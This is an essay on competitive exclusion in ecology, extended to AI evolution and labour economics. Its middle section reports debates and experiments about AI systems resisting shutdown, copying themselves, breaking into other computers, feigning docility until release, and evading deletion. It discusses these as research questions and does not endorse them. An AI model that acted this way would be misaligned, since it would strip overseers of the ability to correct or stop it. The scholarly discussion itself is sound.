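The rule concerns how little food a species can survive on, so a species that grows fastest when food is plentiful may still lose when food is scarce. Two species can coexist on two limiting resources if each needs less of a different one. For example, one alga might need less nitrogen and another less phosphorus. For their coexistence to be stable, each must also use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth.

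### Niche differences and fitness differences

Peter Chesson's theory of coexistence separates two ways competitors can differ. *Species coexistence in a changing world* describes niche differences as those that hold a species back when it is common and protect it when it is rare. Eating different food is an example. Fitness differences are differences in average competitive ability, and they favour the same species however common it is. Species coexist when their niche differences outweigh their fitness differences.

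In the Lotka–Volterra equations, niche overlap is

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁)

When the two α values are equal and species 2 has the larger carrying capacity, its fitness advantage is K₂/K₁, and the species coexist if

K₂/K₁ < 1/ρ

In the second case in the table, the advantage is 3 and the limit is 2, so species 1 disappears. In the third, the advantage is still 3 but the limit is 5, so both species survive. How much two species overlap is therefore not enough to predict whether they will coexist. Two very similar species can coexist if they are evenly matched, and two fairly different ones may not if one is much stronger.

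Some ecologists have proposed that many species are so evenly matched that their numbers drift at random, an idea called neutral theory. *Different but equal* argues that this is very unlikely, because species that live together differ in many ways and all those differences would have to cancel out exactly.

Chesson's framework has done well in some tests. According to *An excess of niche differences maximizes ecosystem functioning*, researchers have used a version of it to predict accurately which annual plants would outcompete others. The relative importance of niche and fitness differences probably varies. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found that, in laboratory experiments with a yeast and a bacterium, fitness differences explained 48% of the variation in how strongly the two species coexisted, while niche differences explained 8.5%.

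### Warblers and finches

In the 1950s Robert MacArthur studied five species of warbler that lived together in the spruce woods of Maine and Vermont. They were closely related and similar in size, and they ate mostly insects, so some ornithologists thought they shared a niche. MacArthur wanted to know what was "preventing all but one from being exterminated by competition" (quoted in Ecological Society of America, *Population Ecology of Some Warblers of Northeastern Coniferous Forests*, 2016).

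MacArthur divided the trees into 16 feeding positions and recorded where each species fed, according to Stanford University's *MacArthur's Warblers*. Cape May warblers fed near the top. The National Park Service describes Blackburnian warblers as also feeding high up, but closer to the trunk. Bay-breasted and black-throated green warblers used the middle of the tree, with the black-throated greens staying further out along the branches. Myrtle warblers searched the lowest branches.

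The warblers were less neatly separated than they look in textbook drawings, which often give each bird its own section of the tree. Sherry and Kent (2022), in *Extensions and limitations of MacArthur (1958)*, point out that MacArthur knew the species shared some of their food. He thought that differences in how they searched also mattered. The bay-breasted warbler, for example, moved slowly and probably found more well-hidden caterpillars than faster birds did. MacArthur's condition for coexistence was that each species should limit its own numbers more than it limits those of the others, which allows for considerable overlap.

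Sherry and Kent doubt that warblers divide up their food as much as MacArthur believed. Later studies of warbler diets found that competing species eat many of the same insects. Sherry and Kent suggest that each species has instead become good at searching particular surfaces, because many species together keep food scarce. If they are right, competition can lead species that need the same resources to use different methods.

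Competition can also cause similar species to evolve bodies that differ more, which biologists call character displacement. When two such species live together, the individuals least like the rival species may get more food and leave more offspring. Hutchinson describes an example that the ornithologist David Lack found among Galápagos ground finches. Where *Geospiza fortis* and *Geospiza fuliginosa* live on the same island, their bills clearly differ in size. On two small islands where only one of them lives, its bill is intermediate in size, which presumably suits it to medium-sized food.

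Lack had earlier thought the differences in diet were incidental, but changed his mind after reading Gause. The pattern is good evidence for displacement, though the available seeds can also differ between islands. Competition doesn't always make species more different. *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences* cites research in which competition limited the evolution of niche differences and instead led to rapid changes in competitive ability.

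### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, look like a clear exception to competitive exclusion. They all need light, carbon dioxide and mostly the same nutrients, and the water mixes too much for most of them to live in separate places. In summer, nutrients are often so scarce that competition should be severe. Yet *Sustaining phytoplankton diversity* reports that surface waters usually contain up to ten dominant species and many hundreds of rarer ones.

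Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, thought many plankton species coexist mainly because conditions change before one species can displace the others. He compared the time one species needs to displace another with the time the environment takes to change. In a laboratory culture, exclusion finishes long before conditions change. For algae, which reproduce over days or weeks, the two times are similar, so a change of season may stop a species from being displaced. Birds and mammals live for years and have to cope with every season, so exclusion can continue through the changes.

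Hardin's example of a savings bank shows how slow exclusion can be. The bank has two depositors and pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each account. Hardin says the depositor with the higher rate will eventually own practically everything. If the accounts start equal, however, it will take about 47,000 years for one to become 100 times as large as the other, and few environments stay the same for that long.

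But a changing environment does not guarantee that species will coexist. If one species does better on average, it can still eventually displace the others, unless they recover whenever they become rare. Bad years can also wipe out a rare species by chance. Hutchinson saw this risk as the main difficulty for his explanation, because fossils in the mud of one pond showed that several species of algae had remained common together for centuries or longer.

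He also discussed other explanations. A predator can help a weaker competitor by eating the stronger one. In the second case in the table, a predator that kept species 2 at 1,500 would leave room for 250 of species 1, which would otherwise die out. Species can also help each other. Some algae need vitamins that others release, which can make α negative, so that more of one species means more room for the other. Poor competitors, such as some annual plants, may also survive by reaching empty places first and spreading again before stronger species arrive.

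Even constant surroundings may allow more species than the simple theory does. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a mathematical model in which any number of species could live on four resources. Earlier proofs that this was impossible assumed that each species' growth rate rises in a straight line with the amount of each resource. Real growth usually levels off when food is plentiful, because an animal can eat only so much.

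### How well exclusion holds in nature

If two similar species coexist, a supporter of the exclusion principle can always say they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin accepted that this makes it impossible to test the principle by itself. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody can find a body free of all forces, but the law is still useful as part of a larger theory. Cole (1960) replied in *Competitive Exclusion* that such a "trite maxim" might lead ecologists to neglect important evidence.

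I think Cole's worry is fair when ecologists look for a difference only after they have seen two species coexist. The principle is much easier to test when researchers first measure how the species affect each other and then predict the outcome, as they have with annual plants.

Competition is often hard to observe in the field. Hutchinson considered *Gammarus* one of the clearest cases, but *G. deubeni* was missing from some apparently suitable waters that had no *G. pulex* either. In Oregon, one species of salamander could drive another out of the dampest sites, but in most years there were plenty of good sites that neither used, so competition probably mattered only in unusually dry years. Other ecologists pointed out that animals often have more than enough food. Hutchinson concluded that animal communities look as if competition had shaped them, but even the best-studied cases had gaps.

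Sherry and Kent describe an experiment in Louisiana in which migrating birds, including warblers, noticeably reduced insect numbers. Most of the species studied gained weight faster when fewer migrants were around. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* found that competition helps set both the warm and cool edges of species' ranges. Overall, the evidence is stronger that competitors limit a species' range and numbers than that they often eliminate it completely.

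## Does the niche analogy fit machines and people?

Machines differ from living populations in several ways, some of which matter more than others for predicting competition. For example, a *Paramecium* divides in two when it has enough bacteria to eat, but a chatbot with plenty of electricity runs in more copies only if a company starts them, usually because customers will pay.

### Five conditions

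Ecologists' competition equations describe self-sustaining populations whose individuals reproduce until something limits them. Predictions about how competitors change over time, such as finches evolving different bills, also require individuals to vary and to inherit traits.

| Condition | *Paramecium* | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Each animal divides by itself | Companies start new copies, though some models have copied themselves in experiments |
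| Inheritance | Offspring closely resemble parents | Copied files are identical |
| Variation | Random mutations | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Limit on growth | Food and waste | Chips, electricity and what customers will pay |
| Persistence without makers | Yes | No |

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that AI could compete with us for a niche only if it is alive, in the sense of being able to evolve. That condition seems too strict, because Gause's explanation of his results did not require either species to evolve, and a million identical copies of a program need as much electricity as a million slightly different ones.

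Evolution matters for what machines might become, and Hintze tested whether language models are capable of it. The easiest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that holds its adjustable numbers, or weights, but the copies are exact, so there is no variation for evolution to act on. Hintze therefore used tiny networks that reproduce through a short program that acts as their genome. Running the program trains a new network to write out the same program, and any errors it makes become mutations. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal. One mutation, for example, saved the new network under a filename that no program would look up. Hintze then added comments, which computers ignore, to the program, and a misspelling in one comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. So language models can have heritable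 variation, though someone has to set them up for it.

In another version, the networks copied their own weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as errors accumulated. In 12 others, a mutation disabled the instruction that caused mutations. Networks with this change no longer had fatally flawed offspring, so they took over, and evolution stopped. Hintze concludes that evolution in such machines may limit itself, because a program, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

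Large models are easy to copy, but using one to train a new model takes a lot of computing time. Hintze trained a new network on text generated by a small pretrained language model. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the new network beat guessing on standard tests by only a third as much as the original model did. Producing 100 better-trained networks would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

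Present AI fails the last condition most clearly, since it depends on people to make chips, run power stations and replace broken parts. A 2022 essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help. *The Next Evolution* reports that the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about evolving machines in 1863, thought they would probably look after us for as long as they needed us to maintain and reproduce them.

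Dependence can even become partnership. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines parents' AI devices passing their algorithms to their children's devices, so that selection would act on families and their machines together. But a machine that depends on some people can still displace others, just as wheat depends on farmers to sow it but has replaced much wild grassland.

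### When North America met South America

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known attempt to apply competitive exclusion to machines and people. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which he described as full of marsupials, including equivalents of rats, deer and tigers, before land rose at Panama and joined it to North America. In his account, placental mammals from the north had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to affect people the same way in a completely free market.

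The history is more complicated than that. Many of South America's native mammals were placentals too, including its sloths, armadillos and hoofed grazers. Some animals crossed the sea millions of years before the land bridge was complete, and the extinctions went on for far longer than a few thousand years. Animals also moved north, including armadillos, porcupines and opossums, all of which still live in the United States.

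South American mammals did fare worse overall. In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2020), Juan Carrillo and colleagues used about 20,000 fossil records to find out why. They found that South America's native mammals died out at a higher rate than those from the north. The northern mammals did not cross at a higher rate or produce new species faster once they arrived.

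This could mean that northern mammals outcompeted them, but newly arrived predators or a changing climate could have had the same effect. The timing rules out Moravec's explanation in at least one important case. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues reported in 2013 that South America's large pouched predators declined and disappeared before large placental carnivores arrived. *Thylacosmilus*, a marsupial-like animal with sabre teeth, never met the sabre-toothed cats that later hunted there.

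Moravec's general claim also risks being circular. If survival is the only evidence that a species was superior, inferior species lose by definition. Ecologists can avoid this by measuring competitors beforehand, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for machines and people, partly because the two rarely live on the same resources. The American mammals therefore show that many natives can die out shortly after newcomers arrive, but they are weak evidence that natives almost always do.

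### Specialists and generalists

If machines were all narrow specialists, they would overlap with people in many small areas instead of one large one. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) describes AI as a growing number of "species" that each fill a specialist niche, such as examining retinal scans or recognising voices. Shadbolt expected this speciation to continue and thought general AI was unlikely any time soon. His evidence was that skill in one task had transferred badly to others. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but attempts to make it do a doctor's work produced only assistants for routine tasks.

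General-purpose models have made much of this argument outdated, along with Kelly's similar claim that specialised minds would win. A single model can now help with research, translate a letter or draft a contract. Shadbolt noticed the start of this change, mentioning that GPT-3 could adapt to a wide range of tasks.

Specialisation has partly moved from the model to the job that people give it. One copy of a model may check invoices while another tutors a child, and the two could swap jobs the next day. A warbler can't swap roles with a thrasher in this way. The niche of a general model therefore depends largely on how people use it, and it can widen without any change in the model. This makes the ecological comparison harder to apply, because ecologists usually assume that a species' niche will stay much the same from week to week when they measure it.

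Narrow systems may still be the better choice where cost matters. Hintze found that very small networks could evolve to do one simple task perfectly, and such networks take few enough resources to rebuild in every generation. Engineers also combine models with different specialities into larger systems. Shadbolt's picture still describes many AI products quite well, but it no longer gives much reason to expect machines to stay out of any particular kind of work.

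### The case that competition breeds selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI whether or not anyone wants it to. Selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and people copy the successful ones. Hendrycks concluded that competition between companies and between militaries would favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, even if they have no intentions.

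He gave several reasons. Organisations will hand more decisions to AI because rivals that do so will beat those that don't. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better. An agent embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to keep running.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses, makes it easier to see what this argument depends on:

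Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly a system shows some trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average change in the trait from a system to its successors, such as a change engineers make in retraining.

Suppose half of all AI systems resist being switched off, and their successors always inherit this trait. If customers dislike it, and resistant systems leave one successor each while the others leave three, the resistant share falls from 50% to 25%. If resistant systems are hard to remove, and leave three successors each while the others leave two, their share rises to 60%. AI evolves in both cases, so showing that it evolves doesn't show that it will become selfish.

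In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what a market might select. Each population had 20 agents that answered the same multiplication problems. All ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit per token written, so agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

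After 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. The second market rewarded brevity rather than wrong answers, and its surviving instructions included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell because a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. The agents had no information about the payments and got no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

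This supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because selection produced a harmful trait that nobody asked for. But the agents became useless rather than power-hungry, and a real customer would soon stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that checking would prevent some such failures, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't check the answers.

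### Wolves, dogs and sheep

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They start from Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Bacteria in a flask are a typical case of Darwinian evolution, while most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply but do not vary.

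Boudry and Friederich place AI in this space. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so AI systems have mixed ancestry, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers may also replace a whole design at once, which natural selection could hardly do. Such redesign would make the second term of the Price equation large. They argue that the most important difference is that people with foresight choose which variants to make and, above all, which to keep.

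Their main comparison is with animal breeding. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with it because breeders and nature both change a population by letting some individuals leave more offspring than others. But breeding and natural selection can have opposite results. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people. The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction, which is why some biologists consider cats only partly domesticated. By this test, AI is thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to release and which to retire.

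Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He argues that AI will undergo natural selection under a broad definition that includes breeding, but then predicts the results of the blind kind that produced lions and parasites.

They also deny that ruthless market competition amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The authors admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. To the concern about understanding, they reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though the authors mention that some potato varieties turned out poisonous.

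A selfish AI that understood its situation might pretend to be docile until after its release. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it does little to rule out such deception if selfishness can arise in another way, such as through training on difficult goals.

Their distinction between breeding and blind selection is sound, but breeders don't control everything they select. Darwin called some of what they do unconscious selection, and *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* reports his view that natural selection inevitably continues inside environments that people create. The market that charged for tokens is a modern example, because its designers chose the rule but got inaccuracy along with brevity.

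Domestication also protects the breeder more than anyone else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI to kill. Even docile animals can be bad for third parties. During the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted tenant farmers to make room for sheep. An AI system could similarly displace people without being selfish, if its owner gained from replacing them.

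### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, the world of self-copying programs that produced parasites, is an example of an ecosystem scenario, although it stayed inside its computer.

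They think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected cattle for traits such as the taste of their milk, which didn't affect whether they could control the animals. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. A summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, adds that a dangerous system need not be cleverer than humans. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

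The paper also warns that imperfect attempts to delete evolving AI would make matters worse by sparing whatever was best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, rice farmers who pulled up the weeds they recognised selected for barnyard grass that looks like rice.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts their distinction but does not share their alarm. One of their examples of AI moving towards an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether it is better. Boudry points out that people chose the tests. He also thinks greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape, since chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control.

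The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes code and uses the internet has some means of escape. But the two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Müller and colleagues mainly ask what a more capable system could do, and Boudry mainly asks whether it would have any reason to do it.

They also disagree about who does the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so Müller and colleagues think its development looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes selected medieval crops, and that this was still breeding. If criminals select AI for its ability to attack computers, he blames the criminals' intentions, not blind evolution. The distinction is reasonable for a theory of evolution, but it would make little difference to the people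 harmed by the attacks.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They also argued that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 trials would miss the problem about 99% of the time, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

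In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that until recently all breeding worked by judging behaviour. He regards deception by language models as an imitation of deceptive people, not a result of the models' own interests. *Instrumental succession* likewise explains apparent self-preservation in AI as mimicry of human behaviour in the training data. These explanations may be correct, but a program that copies itself takes up the same amount of computer memory whether it is imitating a film character or wants to survive.

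### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that AI that copied itself, varied and competed without human control would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or through malice. The two sides disagree about how close this is and how bad it would be.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave a species poorly suited to life in the wild, though many have survived there. A model trained to be a helpful assistant might similarly be bad at surviving alone at first, and might improve only if its copies varied.

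Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI would help hunt down feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is reassuring only if the machines still need us, because a parasite that kills every host dies too, while a competitor loses nothing when its rival disappears. Boudry acknowledges an exception, that humans drove several species of large mammal to extinction, but replies that those animals had no clever allies, whereas we would have domesticated AI.

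### Copying, surroundings and rules

A useful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population of warblers, but a company can install a new model on all its machines overnight. People might therefore have very little time to adapt to a stronger competitor. The company can also quickly withdraw or retrain a harmful model. Because the copies are identical, one fault can affect them all, but it is also easier to correct.

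Machines might eventually redesign themselves. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a superintelligent AI would plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection, so it would not necessarily acquire the drive to dominate that evolved creatures have. But an AI that planned its own development could still compete with people, and could be just as hard to live beside as one that evolved.

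Most animals have to live largely with the surroundings they find, while people can decide where machines run and what they may do there. Müller and colleagues want humans to have absolute central control over AI reproduction, because any gap would favour systems that could exploit it. But people also rebuild their surroundings to suit machines, so machines can gain space without competing for it. Cities, for example, gave much of their street space to cars.

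People can also make rules about competition, which warblers cannot. Moravec himself thought taxes and other government action would give humans some relief from competition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would need a way to measure when an AI system's ability to evolve had become great enough to require controls. Such rules are hardest to agree on when each company or country fears its rivals will ignore them.

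Hintze's experiments suggest requiring every copy of a model to be exact, a rule that might be easier to check. A population of exact copies could not evolve ways around its restrictions, though a capable enough model might still find one on its own.

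## Would machines that think like us take more of our work?

Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if each makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol. Brynjolfsson (2022) argued in *The Turing Trap* that human-like AI tends to substitute for workers, whereas AI that does what people cannot do tends to complement them. If he is right, workers have reason to prefer AI that thinks differently from us.

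### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, named the trap after Alan Turing, whose test was whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. When a machine copies what workers already do, employers can replace those workers, who then lose bargaining power over their pay and eventually over politics. But a bulldozer lets its driver move far more earth than anyone could with a shovel, and an employer will pay more for the driver's time. Brynjolfsson calls this augmentation and thinks it has mattered much more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which typical wages rose more than tenfold.

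He also thinks imitation produces less wealth. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but still no vaccines or telephones. Yet researchers like to copy human abilities because people already do the task, which proves it is possible, and managers find it easy to put a machine into an existing job. American tax law adds to the incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

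A fully automated society could still share its income with everyone. Brynjolfsson calls the situation a trap because people whose work nobody needs would have little power to demand a share.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task often augments somebody else. Satellite navigation automated knowledge that London taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which helped ordinary drivers compete with them. Brynjolfsson's bulldozer also replaced many people who dug with shovels. On this view, the effect on workers depends on whose tasks the machine takes over, so avoiding human-like AI would not reliably protect them. The reply is convincing for machines that do a few tasks, but less reassuring for machines that do nearly all of them, because few people would have tasks left for the machines to augment.

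Brynjolfsson uses "human-like" mainly to mean having human abilities. His argument also applies to machines that use very different methods from ours, since they can be just as good a substitute for a human worker.

### Engines and horses

Tractors replaced horses on American farms even though they have no legs or muscles and burn fuel instead of eating oats. According to figures from the 1954 farm census in Southeast AgNet (2026), American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules and about 246,000 tractors in 1920. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million horses and mules and 4.69 million tractors. That is nearly five fewer animals for each extra tractor, though trucks and cars also contributed to the decline. In 1959 the USDA counted 2.96 million horses and mules, almost nine-tenths fewer than in 1920.

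Farmers wanted something to pull a plough, and they had good reason to choose the tractor once

c_T / q_T < c_H / q_H

where c is the cost of an hour's use, q is the amount of acceptable work done in that hour, and T and H stand for tractor and horse. How the tractor works inside doesn't appear in the formula.

Differences in ability delayed the switch from horses to tractors. Early tractors ploughed well but were bad at weeding between rows of growing maize, so many farms kept horses for that job. Horses lost this remaining advantage once manufacturers designed tractors that could do the weeding, beginning with the Farmall in the 1920s.

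Thinking like us can still matter indirectly, by raising q. An assistant that shares our concepts may understand a vague request such as "tidy up this report", so it can fit into an office designed around people. A machine with unfamiliar concepts might need its owner to reorganise the whole business first. Thinking like us could make machines quicker to adopt, but it is only one way for them to become good at our jobs.

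People also have options that horses lacked, such as learning another trade, owning the machines and voting. The automatic telephone exchange is a closer precedent. The economist Alex Imas said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026 that replacing telephone operators took 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but at lower pay.

### When different mistakes help

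A machine can be useful to a person who does the same task if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the price of a house, and they are equally accurate. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of their estimates has an error variance (the average squared error, if neither is biased) of

(1 + ρ) / 2

times the variance of either estimate alone. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are unrelated, reduces it by a quarter if ρ is 0.5, and achieves nothing if the two always make the same mistake.

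The benefit shrinks quickly when one of them is much better. If the machine's error variance is 1 and the person's is 9, the best weighted combination has a variance of

9(1 − ρ²) / (10 − 6ρ)

If the errors are unrelated, the best combination has a variance of 0.9, which is 10% lower than the machine's alone, and it gives the person's estimate only a tenth of the weight. A simple average would have a variance of 2.5, which is much worse than ignoring the person. When ρ reaches 1/3, even the best combination is no better than the machine alone. Above that, the person's estimate could help only with a negative weight, which means moving the answer away from what the person said, and few people would trust the correlation enough to do that.

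In general, the person adds something with a positive weight only if

σ_H / σ_M < 1 / ρ

where σ_H and σ_M are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. Ecologists' condition for coexistence has the same form, since a weaker species needs less overlap to survive beside a stronger one. As machines improve, people have to be more different from them to contribute anything.

Machines that think like us would probably share more of our mistakes, because the same shortcuts fail on the same problems. A language model may also have learned popular misconceptions from human writing. But very different minds can still make the same mistake when the evidence is misleading, as with a smudged X-ray, so researchers have to measure ρ rather than infer it from how different a machine seems from us.

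Real teams of people and AI often fail to get even the gains available. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to ignore it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than today's.

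More recent experiments have had mixed results. In a trial of breast-cancer screening on more than 100,000 Swedish women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared the usual two radiologists per scan with a system in which AI decided which scans needed two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% less reading. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added.

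Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. The AI replaced some of what a colleague with different training would have contributed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a less encouraging earlier study, in which experienced open-source software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though those tools date from early 2025.

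### What an hour of work is worth

If machines became better than people at everything, people might still have work because of comparative advantage, which is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things. Suppose a machine provides 20 units of care an hour and a person provides 2. The machine could instead earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, while the person could earn only $1. The machine therefore gives up $50 of design work for each unit of care, and the person gives up only 50 cents. The person has a comparative advantage in care despite being ten times slower.

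This doesn't tell us what the person will earn. If h and m are the units that the person and the machine provide in an hour, and c is the cost of an hour of machine time, including what the machine could have earned elsewhere, then

highest hourly wage = (h / m) × c

If a machine-hour costs $0.10 and anyone can add more machines without limit, competition pushes the price of care down to half a cent per unit, and the person's hour is worth one cent. But if machines are so scarce that each machine-hour could earn $1,000 elsewhere, the same person with the same skill could charge up to $100 an hour, as long as patients were willing to pay it.

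The economics writer Noah Smith popularized the hopeful version of this argument. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) imagined a fixed amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor could produce only $200 in the same appointment. Society would still do better to leave the appointment to the human, because the machine would produce $1,000 more as an engineer than as a doctor.

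Critics told him that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He answered that richer societies find more uses for AI, which raises the value of its time. Recent prices offer some support for this. Patel pointed out that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more in mid-2026 than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had much more computing power. But Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, said that for decades before that, the value of a given amount of computation halved about every 18 months. Three years is too short a period to show that the older trend has ended.

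Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objected that Smith's model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong. One is that hiring somebody costs nothing beyond the wage. If a machine must spend a minute checking each hour of a person's work, and the machine's minute is worth more than the person's hour, the person will not get the job even if they offer to work for free.

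### How low could wages go?

Matthew Barnett gave the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. He guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He started from a standard formula for an economy's output:

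Y = A L^a K^b

L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b

If AGI can do any job, adding machines is like adding workers. With exponents of a = 0.6 for labour and b = 0.4 for capital, ten times as much labour would reduce wages by 60% if nothing else changed. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would stay the same. But suppose land has an exponent of 0.1, leaving 0.3 for capital, and nobody can make more land. Growing labour and capital tenfold would then lower wages by about a fifth, unless technology improved by about 26%.

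Barnett accepts that technology may improve fast enough to raise wages for many years. He doubts that it can do so forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by 10^129 in 30,000 years. That is a good argument about the distant future, but it is little help in predicting wages over the next 20 years.

His more important point is about the lowest wage a market can sustain. In an economy of people, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because starvation would reduce the number of workers until wages recovered. If machines can do the same jobs, the limit becomes the cost of running a machine, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person. People could have a comparative advantage in something and still be unable to live on what it paid.

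Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a conclusion between the two. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumed that AGI could do all valuable work and that computing power would keep growing. In his model, a person's wage can be no higher than

W = A × CEU

where CEU is the amount of computing power needed to replicate the person's work, and A is now the value of one unit of computing power. This is the care example in another form, with the machine time needed to replace a person multiplied by its value.

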